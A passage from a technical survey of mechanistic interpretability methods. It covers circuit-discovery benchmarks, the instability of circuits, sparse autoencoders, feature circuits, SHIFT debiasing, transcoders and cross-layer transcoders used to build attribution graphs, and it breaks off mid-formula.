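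Gradient attribution and learned masks outperformed the other approaches in the benchmark's first comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results on a private test set, with entries from three teams. The table shows the three model–task pairs on which the most methods were tested.

| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen |
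| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Average of that and three EAP variants | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with filtered edges | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

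Exact patching beats EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 but does worse on both Qwen tasks, so exact measurement again does not guarantee a better circuit. EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP in all eleven columns of the full results, which merge addition and subtraction. On CMD the two methods are nearly level: EAP-IG does better in four columns, EAP does better in three, and they tie in four.

The method in the last row recalculates EAP-IG's scores on many resamples of the prompts and discards edges whose scores keep changing sign. Its CMDs were excellent on IOI but poor on multiple choice in Llama, where it had 0.45 and EAP had 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, but they did not compare running times.

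The same method may also need different circuits to do well on each score. On IOI in Gemma-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single series of circuits could achieve both, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 would give a CMD of at least 2.2. Keeping only helpful edges raises CPR, while keeping the strongest edges of either sign tends to lower CMD. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that correctly finds opposing components will include them in small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD.

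In a comparison from October 2026, CPR and CMD favored different methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested JuntaLearner, a method that accounts for interactions between nodes, on all twelve pairs. Another method, MAttr, had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, averaging about 0.24. MAttr averaged about 0.92, which is worse than the CMD of circuits that do nothing.

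MIB also includes InterpBench, a set of models with known circuits. Its creators compiled programs into transformers, then trained new transformers to keep the same circuits with more natural weights. Here a score of 1 means perfect recovery. EAP scores 0.73 and EAP-IG 0.71, so EAP-IG is no better than EAP at finding the right edges, although it leads on CPR. A variant that interpolates internal activations instead of input embeddings scores 0.81. On 16 of these models, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed edges made up about three-quarters of the errors of both EAP and EAP-IG.

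Known circuits are hard to produce, however. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tried the same training on 30 more programs, and only 8 of the resulting models passed its checks. There is no established way to obtain a unique correct circuit for an ordinary language model.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Without a correct circuit to compare against, researchers can at least check whether a method finds the same circuit each time it is run. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on the same prompts. The resulting circuits had nearly the same size and faithfulness, but the edge overlap between any two was typically only 0.5 to 0.7.

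*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* traced the instability to the effects of single edges. Even under exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. The study then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on altered data, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. "Circuit error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

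| How the data changed | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling with replacement leaves out about a third of the prompts each time, which may be why it changes the circuits more than new data does. The study tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

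Some of these circuits were too inaccurate to provide much evidence about whether good circuits are unique, because two circuits that both fail at the task may differ simply because both are wrong. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts.

Different scoring methods also select partly different edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the top 200 edges from two gradient methods in models that grade text. The average overlap was 42%, compared with at most 5.8% expected by chance. The paper interprets the partial overlap as evidence that several subgraphs perform the same function, but inaccurate scores could produce the same result.

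### Different edges, same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether such differences matter, using circuits that perform their task well. In the task, the model sees six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and must produce the sixth. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control mix. ACDC produced 75 circuits, from three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

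The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But edges found only for one band also helped on the others, which is evidence against specialisation. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not reveal different computations either. Repeated runs within one band also gave different edges, which suggests that ACDC was choosing among interchangeable edges.

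A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference, so the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The same tests detected the difference in six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests could still have missed accuracy advantages below about 0.013 to 0.026 on the copying task.

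The study also found that keeping every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, instead of only the edges that ACDC selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit tested by nodes rather than edges can therefore look faithful because of edges it does not contain.

A model's circuits and behaviour sometimes both vary within a task. Sun scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. Grouping problems whose edge rankings correlated at 0.6 or more gave about five families. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number, even though addition gives the same answer in either order. The model's accuracy on a problem type and its reverse sometimes differed by more than 20%. This accuracy gap makes a real difference in mechanism more plausible, but Sun did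 not test whether one family's circuit could solve the other's problems.

### Averaging over paraphrases

Some instability comes from the wording of prompts and the choice of corrupted input, and *Beyond Patching* tries to avoid both. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses no corrupted prompts to find a circuit. It computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over paraphrases of each prompt, which cancels some of the effect of wording. Within each layer, it handles attention and MLP weights separately and stacks the averaged gradients in a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which these gradients vary, and the method keeps enough directions to account for 95% of their squared size. The score of a head or MLP weight matrix $u$ is

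$$I(u) = \text{consistency of its block's gradients} \times \text{share of the main directions that lies in } u$$

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings matched or beat those of the EAP family, and the ten highest-ranked heads for IOI were all in the hand-found circuit. That circuit has 26 heads, so the result shows precision but not completeness. The method ranks components but does not find edges. Its weight gradients also measure how the loss would respond to a change in the weights, not the effect of removing a component. More consistent answers are useful, but they can still be wrong.

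### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It shows that a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews with better than chance accuracy from the activations of a language model with random weights. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still reflected which words were in the review.

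That demonstration concerns classifiers. The evidence on circuits comes from an earlier study by Méloux and colleagues, who trained tiny networks on logical functions and checked every possible explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states. The number grew sharply with network size. They also found such explanations for random networks.

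*The Dead Salmons* recommends running the whole method on a copy of the network with random weights and trusting only results that clearly exceed those from the copy. Conmy and colleagues had done a simple version of this by shuffling a model's weights. Partly trained models can serve as stricter comparisons. These tests can reveal false discoveries, but they cannot show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network.

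### One mechanism, or none identified

The example of two interchangeable heads shows why the same evidence supports both readings. One run of ACDC may return only head $a$ and another only head $b$. Each circuit contains part of the same redundant mechanism and works wherever the other does. But a researcher who saw only head $a$ would wrongly predict that removing it stops the behaviour.

For copying in Pythia models, the evidence favours one mechanism, because the researchers tested what the circuits do and showed that their tests could detect a real difference. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement had the same result. Both tasks are simple, though, and the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. Exhaustive searches have instead found rival algorithms as well as rival sets of edges, but in networks far smaller than any language model. These results are harder to dismiss as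 noise because the searches covered every candidate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* takes a middle position, arguing that instability is expected if the data cannot determine the circuit, but that some of it may come from small samples and inaccurate scores.

On either reading, a single run does not identify the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This finds a stable core but can discard parts that substitute for one another. If half the runs return head $a$ and half return head $b$, neither appears in most runs, so the core omits both. Combining the circuits from all runs would keep both heads, and ablating the combined circuit in the full model would show whether anything else can still produce the answer.

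## From attention heads to learned features, 2024

Even if every search found the same heads, the circuit might not explain the behaviour. A circuit identifies which heads matter on a set of prompts, but explaining the mechanism also requires knowing what each head does, and most heads do several things.

### Heads with several jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and found only 14 that seemed to have a single role. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, also copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. On test prompts written for these two tasks, ablating 10.2 did more damage on both than ablating any other head in layer 10. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that both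 continues sequences and completes acronyms. The two roles conflict after "the First Limited Corporation," where "Second" and "FLC" are both plausible.

Units that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. Ablating a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions at once, so, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, the result shows that the head matters but not which function it serves. But a head that appears in two circuits is not necessarily polysemantic. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that most of the GPT-2 Medium heads that copy the name in IOI also copy the colour in a task about coloured objects. Those heads may have one function, copying, that both tasks need.

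### Superposition

Single neurons are often polysemantic too, and the leading explanation in 2024 was superposition. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A model could therefore represent many more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. Each neuron would then help represent many features.

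In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, representing them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

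In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each register cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two register −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each registers only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them registers 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. A network can tolerate this interference if features rarely occur together.

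Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tentatively claims the first example of superposition in a real language model. Several neurons respond to "social security", and each also responds to a different set of other phrases. Only "social security" activates them all, so their combined activity identifies it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity, since superposition may cause only some polysemanticity.

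If the superposition hypothesis is right, the model contains interpretable units, but they do not match its individual neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, mentions attempts to train models without superposition, which made some neurons easier to interpret and others harder. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and look for the directions that correspond to these units after training.

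### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from examples of a model's activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is its direction in the model. Training minimises

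$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The penalty uses the sum of the active features' sizes because a count of them, though ideal, has no useful gradient. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the activations at "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" might split into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and sports. A person infers these labels after training from the text on which each feature activates.

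The error term, $\epsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the features fail to reconstruct. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, which had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Replacing the residual stream after one layer with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58. By the usual measure this recovers 92–97% of the loss, but 0% on that measure is the loss with those activations set to zero, which is a very weak baseline.

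By studying attention heads, Wang and colleagues had found that the IOI circuit transmits a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they had not determined what the signal consists of. Kissane and colleagues answered this question using SAE features. They ablated features in layer 5 one at a time, and three of these ablations noticeably lowered the logit difference. The three features all activate on a repeated name and indicate whether its first mention came before or after "and".

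They then tested this idea without SAEs. They patched in attention outputs from prompts with new names, new absolute positions and a new distance between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". This patch kept 93% of the logit difference, measured relative to zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" kept 43%.

### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues turned SAE features into the nodes of a circuit. They split the activations of every attention layer, MLP and residual-stream state as follows:

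$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Because the error term is included, the right-hand side equals $x$ exactly, so inserting it into the model changes no output. It does allow researchers to patch each feature separately. Their method then works like this:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store every feature activation and error term at every token position.
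2. Estimate the effect of patching each one, and average over the prompts.
3. Keep the features and error terms whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Score the edges between them in a similar way, and apply a second threshold.

Step 2 can use attribution patching, which was usually accurate for features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps. Their version blends activations at one place in the model, so they have to recompute the gradients for each successive layer. EAP-IG blends the whole prompt instead. If there is no corrupted prompt, the method estimates the effect of setting each node to zero.

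An edge's score multiplies three quantities: how much the upstream node $u$ changes between the prompts, how strongly that affects the downstream node $d$, and how strongly $d$ affects the metric. If $u$ changes by −2, $d$ changes by 0.8 per unit of $u$, and the metric changes by 0.5 per unit of $d$, the edge scores −0.8. Edges between the residual stream in one layer and the next need a correction, because part of the influence runs through the attention and MLP features $m$ in between, which have edges of their own:

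$$\text{score}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial M}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_m \frac{\partial d}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial u}\right)(u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

If 0.3 of the 0.8 runs through an MLP feature, the direct edge scores only 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5.

### Subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four variants of this task and ran the same search with neurons for comparison. They measured faithfulness using mean ablation. The last two columns describe the circuits they interpreted by hand, for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have".

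| Model | Feature circuit that explains most of the performance | Neurons needed to explain half | Size of the interpreted circuit | Its faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | About 100 nodes | About 1,500 | 86 nodes | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | About 500 nodes | About 50,000 | 223 nodes | 0.21 |

The comparison flatters the features. An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair and also report results without error nodes. Removing the ones in the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those in the attention layers and MLPs did less harm. They also evaluated only the last two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words. (In 2026 other researchers found that neurons can give circuits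 as sparse as features do.)

The feature circuits did well on completeness. Ablating only a few of their nodes left the model unable to do the task, even with every error term kept in place. Getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average interpretability rating was 32.6 for random neurons, 52.8 for random features and 62.3 for features from the agreement circuit. The raters were machine-learning researchers, so other people might have given less consistent ratings.

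In the interpreted circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and help bring the subject's number to that position. In Pythia, over 85% of these features also appear in the circuit for phrases like "the secretaries near the cars". This account is more specific than a list of heads, but the circuits small enough for a person to label accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

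Marks and colleagues also automated the choice of which behaviours to study. They clustered passages of text by the model's internal state or gradients and computed a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. The circuit for one cluster, about continuing numbered lists, combined general features that increment numbers with narrower ones that detect a particular number in a repeated pattern. Evaluating so many circuits remains an open problem.

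### Removing a bias by hand

Readable features let a person edit a circuit. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained classifiers on top of the two models to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifiers learned mostly gender.

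The team found the feature circuit behind each classifier and inspected every feature in it. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit irrelevant to profession, and set those features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained each classifier's final layer on the same biased biographies with the features still removed.

The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced test set. An unbiased classifier would score about 50% on gender. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups, such as male nurses.

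| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
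| Similarity to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. In Gemma, removing the features also damaged information about profession, and SHIFT without retraining did worse than the keyword method. Removing random features had almost no effect in either model. The neurons were too hard to interpret to choose by hand, so the team selected them automatically with labelled balanced data that SHIFT doesn't use, but the result was still much worse.

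The task may have been too easy to show that SHIFT needs features from inside the model. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that ablating only the 10 features at Pythia's embedding layer gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training text and training a classifier on an early layer gave 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, and required no SAE. The post criticizes the dataset rather than SHIFT. Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, which SHIFT is meant to reveal. But success on a bias that a word list can remove is poor evidence that SHIFT would work on one that appears only in the model's later computation.

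### Transcoders

An SAE describes a model's state at one place but doesn't explain how an MLP turns one state into the next. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it. Patching or gradients can measure the link between the two features on a given prompt, but the link may differ on another prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a Polish surname feature that activates a later feature on one prompt. We can't tell from that prompt whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

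They therefore trained transcoders, an idea that others had proposed but not explored in detail. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its output $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ has to match what the MLP produces from $x$, not $x$ itself:

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The transcoder is itself a wide MLP in which few units are active at a time, so it can take the original's place.

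This makes the link between two features simple. When feature $i$ in an early layer activates, it adds $z_i$ times its decoder vector $d_i$ to the residual stream. A feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Since the stream is a sum, feature $i$'s direct contribution to feature $j$, before the ReLU, is

$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

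The dot product comes from trained weights and is the same for every prompt, while $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 2.0 when its activation is 4, and nothing when it is off. Ranking all earlier features by their dot products shows which other surnames could activate feature $j$, without running the model. Normalisation also rescales each contribution by a prompt-dependent factor, which Dunefsky and colleagues measure and then treat as a constant. Even with a large dot product, feature $j$ may not activate, because other contributions may cancel the one from feature $i$.

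To find a circuit, the method starts from one feature on one prompt, computes the contributions of all earlier features and heads, keeps the largest, and repeats the process from each of those. It treats attention patterns as fixed when tracing contributions through heads, so the circuit shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. In IOI, this would omit how the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

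As a test, the researchers tried to work out what randomly chosen features do without seeing the text that activates them. They traced the circuit for one feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature activates on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the text that activates it confirmed this.

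### Greater-Than again, and how good the imitation is

Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced the Greater-Than behaviour to a few late MLPs, including the one in layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced that MLP with a transcoder and ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". The three features that varied most across the prompts each activate on a range of start years and raise the logits of the years that follow. The weights alone supported the same explanation, because the strongest links into these features, through head 1 of layer 9, came from features for two-digit numbers.

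They then kept only the $k$ features or neurons that varied most and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score, perhaps because that feature raises all years about equally. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, but the transcoder never recovered all of it.

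In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders raised the model's loss no more than SAEs trained on MLP outputs did, for the same number of active features. Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched the transcoders. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, the team found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. These tests replaced one MLP at a time, so they don't show how errors would accumulate in a circuit that passes through several transcoders.

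### The price of readable units

Both methods require training extra models first. Sparse feature circuits need an SAE at every attention layer, MLP and residual-stream state, which *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* identifies as an obstacle to using them on larger models. Training a transcoder for one layer took 30 minutes to 3.5 hours on a single processor, not counting about 200 trial runs to choose the settings for GPT-2 small.

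In a sparse feature circuit, the original MLPs still run, so patching a feature intervenes on the model itself, and the error nodes hold the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. A transcoder instead replaces the MLP's computation with a different one, which introduces replacement error.

Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding error nodes to transcoder circuits as well. Suppose an MLP contributes 2.0 to a later feature on some prompt, but the transcoder's features account for only 1.7. An error node worth 0.3 makes the total correct for that prompt, but it does not show which earlier features produced the missing 0.3, or whether the MLP produced the other 1.7 in the way the transcoder does. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, have the same problem.

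## How an attribution graph is built, 2025

Dunefsky and colleagues tested their transcoders by replacing one MLP at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP at once and drew the result as an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt combine to produce the next token. The Anthropic team studied two of the company's models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and 18L, a small research model with 18 layers.

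In their first example, 18L continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". It completes the acronym with "DAG", to which it gives a probability of 99.2%. The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. "DAG" is also a single token, so the model has to settle all three letters in one step. (Strictly, the token is "dag", because the model marks capitals with a separate token.)

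### Features that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all of them together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of the MLP in that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, the features in that layer have activations

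$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The CLT's estimate of the MLP's output then adds up the contributions of that layer's features and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. A feature in the first of these layers has 17 decoder vectors, and a feature in the last has one.

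Training adjusts all the layers jointly to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP's real output, $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors taken together, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. As in an SAE, the two terms penalise poor reconstruction and active features. The SAE penalty grows in proportion to a feature's activation, but the tanh function levels off at 1. It is 0.46 at an input of 0.5 and already 0.995 at an input of 3, so beyond that point a stronger activation costs almost nothing extra. This comes closer to counting the active features. Including the length of the decoder vectors stops the CLT from evading the penalty by shrinking its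 activations and enlarging its decoders to compensate.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce shorter graphs because their features can write to several layers. The residual stream in many models grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information for later layers to read it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification adds another feature to the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such a graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the CLT's graph has Copenhagen features only in layer 1. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. The shorter graph may be misleading, however, because the model may really perform the steps that the CLT merges.

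### What the training costs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, starting from 300,000 features. The table describes the largest one for each model.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Average number of features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

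They did not publish how much computing these runs took, but they estimated what others would need to train CLTs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours, or 160 days. Each CLT is trained once and can then be used for every prompt, whereas ACDC and attribution patching need no training.

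Memory can be a bigger obstacle than processing time when training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In a joint review of replications by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that the decoders take up most of the memory and that their size grows with the square of the number of layers. Storing the activations of every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, so most researchers have to generate activations in small batches as they train. In the review's own tests, CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

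Few outside groups have to train their own transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method two months after the original paper, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library behind it. The library's page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, lists ready-made CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. It lists only per-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models and the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers who want to train their own CLT can use *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library that also builds attribution graphs.

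### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a trained CLT and leave attention unchanged. They call the result the replacement model. At each layer, the CLT's features take the residual stream as input, and the sum of their contributions replaces the MLP's output.

With the largest CLT, 18L's replacement model predicted the same next token as 18L on 50% of a varied set of text samples. The samples came only from places where 18L predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes every token that 18L got wrong, as well as easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, on which the two models would probably agree more often. The 50% therefore doesn't describe ordinary text. Matching 18L's prediction is also harder than it sounds, because one bad reconstruction anywhere in the model can change the predicted token.

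On the other half of these samples, the replacement model gives a different answer from 18L, so its features cannot explain why 18L gave its answer. Errors accumulate from layer to layer. The CLT read only the original model's activations during training, but in the replacement model it reads activations that its own imperfect reconstructions have already altered.

### An exact match on one prompt

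To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which applies to a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record what happens inside it, and then make three changes:

1. Replace the MLPs with the CLT, as before.
2. Fix every attention pattern and every normalisation factor at its recorded value.
3. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the MLP's recorded output and the CLT's estimate of it.

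The local replacement model's outputs then match the original's exactly. Both models start from the same token embeddings. The first layer's attention has the same pattern and inputs, so it produces the same output. The CLT's features receive the same residual stream as the original MLP, and their estimate plus the recorded error equals that MLP's output by definition. The next layer therefore starts from the same state in both models, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer, up to the logits.

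Even a CLT with random weights would give an exact match, because the error terms would correct everything it got wrong. So the match is not evidence that the CLT computes the answer the way the original model does.

Suppose an MLP receives a single number $x$ and outputs $x^2$, while the CLT has learned to output $2x$. On a prompt where $x = 3$, the MLP outputs 9 and the CLT outputs 6, so an error term of 3 makes up the difference. If a researcher then changes $x$ to 4, the MLP outputs 16, but the local replacement model outputs 8 + 3 = 11, because the error term stays at the value recorded for the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate at one point and becomes less accurate further away. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise stresses that the local replacement model and the original model behave identically only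 on the given input.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- **Token embeddings**, one for each token in the prompt.
- **Features**, one for each CLT feature that is active at a given token position.
- **Error nodes**, one for each error term. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the CLT explains where they come from.
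- **Outputs**, one for each likely next token. The graph includes enough of these to cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten.

In the acronym example, "dag" alone has more than 95% of the probability, so the graph has one output node. 18L averages 88 active features per token, so the prompt's eight tokens would produce about 700 feature nodes.

An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

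$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \times w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight, which measures how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. In Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders, the virtual weight between two features at the same position was the dot product of one decoder vector and one encoder vector. A CLT feature writes to several layers, and attention heads may carry what it writes to other positions, so the formula becomes

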